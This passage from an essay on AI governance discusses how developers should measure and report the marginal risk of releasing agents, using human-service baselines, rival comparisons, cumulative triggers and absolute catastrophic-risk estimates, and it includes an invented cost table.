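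A careful developer may reduce the total risk by staying in the field, so stopping alone isn't necessarily the right choice. For instance, it might develop protections that others adopt, in which case its marginal risk could be negative. But the developer has a strong financial interest in reaching this conclusion and usually makes the estimate itself.

Companies can also use comparisons with rivals to encourage cooperation. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections, delaying its own models if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to require such a case for its own models if it has a clear lead. These promises give rivals some reason to be careful, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Little direct evidence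 so far shows whether marginal-risk policies have made developers more or less willing to cooperate.

The law sometimes holds each contributor responsible for a harm even when no single one made the difference. In an example from GovAI, a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. The worker would have fallen ill without any one of the mines, but courts in some places would still hold every mine operator liable. GovAI suggests that a similar argument could apply to AI companies, especially one that had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards because a rival did, though it doesn't offer a full legal analysis.

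### Whether a cheap human service makes the harm acceptable

A human-service baseline can show what attackers would do without the agent. It does not show that society has accepted the harm, even though the services have operated openly for many years.

Websites could reduce fake accounts by demanding a phone number from every visitor, but many ask only after suspicious activity, presumably because their operators would rather tolerate some abuse than lose legitimate users. An operator who makes this choice has accepted some spam on their own behalf, but the victims of scams run from those accounts had no say in it.

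There is more evidence that people have tried and failed to stop the harm than that they accept it. For example, Twitter has suspended many accounts at once, hCaptcha changes its tests, and Russia has banned third-party registration. CAPTCHA-solving farms survive largely because they can hire workers in many countries for very little money, so their survival doesn't show that anyone approves of them.

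Accepting the present amount of abuse doesn't mean accepting more. A forum whose volunteers can remove 1,000 spam posts a day may tolerate 900, but if an agent doubled that to 1,800, the volunteers would leave 800 online every day, which would be a serious problem.

If society has only failed to stop the harm, it may succeed later, which would change the baseline. In the earlier forum example, the new agent helped only attackers who couldn't hire people. If police closed every human service, the agent would help every attacker. It would also make the closures less effective, because the cost of a thousand accounts would rise from $3 to only $6, rather than to $8, the cost with the older agent. If the agent is a downloadable model, its developer couldn't withdraw it then.

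In a scam compound, an agent that costs as much as a trafficked worker gives the operator no uplift, but forced labour is not an acceptable standard. If a government later frees the workers, the operator can use the agent to keep defrauding people.

The price of a human service is good evidence about what attackers can do today but very weak evidence about what society should permit. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view of AI risk in general. It says that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public discussion and suitable institutions.

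### What to report

The evaluator should report two baselines, one fixed at a stated date and one current. Both should include hired people, at the prices of each baseline's date. In this invented report, the developer wants to release an agent in December 2026 and has chosen January 2023 as its fixed date.

| Means available to the attacker | Cost per successful attack |
|---|---|
| People and tools without modern AI, January 2023 | $100 |
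| People and tools without modern AI, December 2026 | $80 |
| The same, plus existing AI models | $60 |
| The same, plus the new agent | $51 |

The new agent cuts the current cost by 15%, bringing the total fall since 2023 to 49%. Of the $49 saved, $20 comes from cheaper labour and ordinary tools, $20 from earlier AI models and $9 from the new agent. This breakdown addresses the industry's complaint that using a fixed baseline means blaming AI for every change in the world. If the evaluator later has to move the baseline date, perhaps because a human service has closed, the report should also continue the old series so that nobody can hide an increase by resetting the baseline.

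The developer should also apply its trigger to the cumulative change. AI as a whole has cut the cost from $80 to $51, or 36%, so a 20% trigger would require action even though the new agent's own 15% would not. If developers act only when a single model causes a large jump, many small reductions can add up without anyone acting. A cumulative trigger arguably holds the latest developer responsible for what earlier ones did, so a fairer response would be for all the developers to strengthen their safeguards together. That is one way to follow the ICML paper's advice to prepare to reduce aggregate risk.

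Estimates of percentage savings should come with estimates of harm. Cutting the cost of CAPTCHA solving by 15% may save 30 cents per thousand solved and add no victims, while the same percentage cut for ransomware could make thousands of small firms profitable to attack.

Where the stakes are extreme, the report should also give the absolute risk. As a rough guide to what counts as extreme, the Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if the company adds little to the industry's total risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's regular risk reports assess both absolute and marginal risk.

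An estimate of the overall risk will often be a wide range, but still useful. Suppose an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%, and believes that a new model adds 0.01 percentage points. The addition looks small in either case. If the chance is 0.1%, a government might reasonably leave the decision to the developer. If it is 5%, the government would have good reason to intervene across the whole industry, but it couldn't learn this from a report that gave only the 0.01-point increase.

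If a developer's case for release relies partly on a rival's model, the developer should name the model, publish its evidence about the rival's safeguards and state who approved the argument. The report should also state what would prompt a new assessment. For an agent that competes with hired people, a new assessment could be required if the human price doubles, a major service closes or a new tool lets the agent do more of the job.
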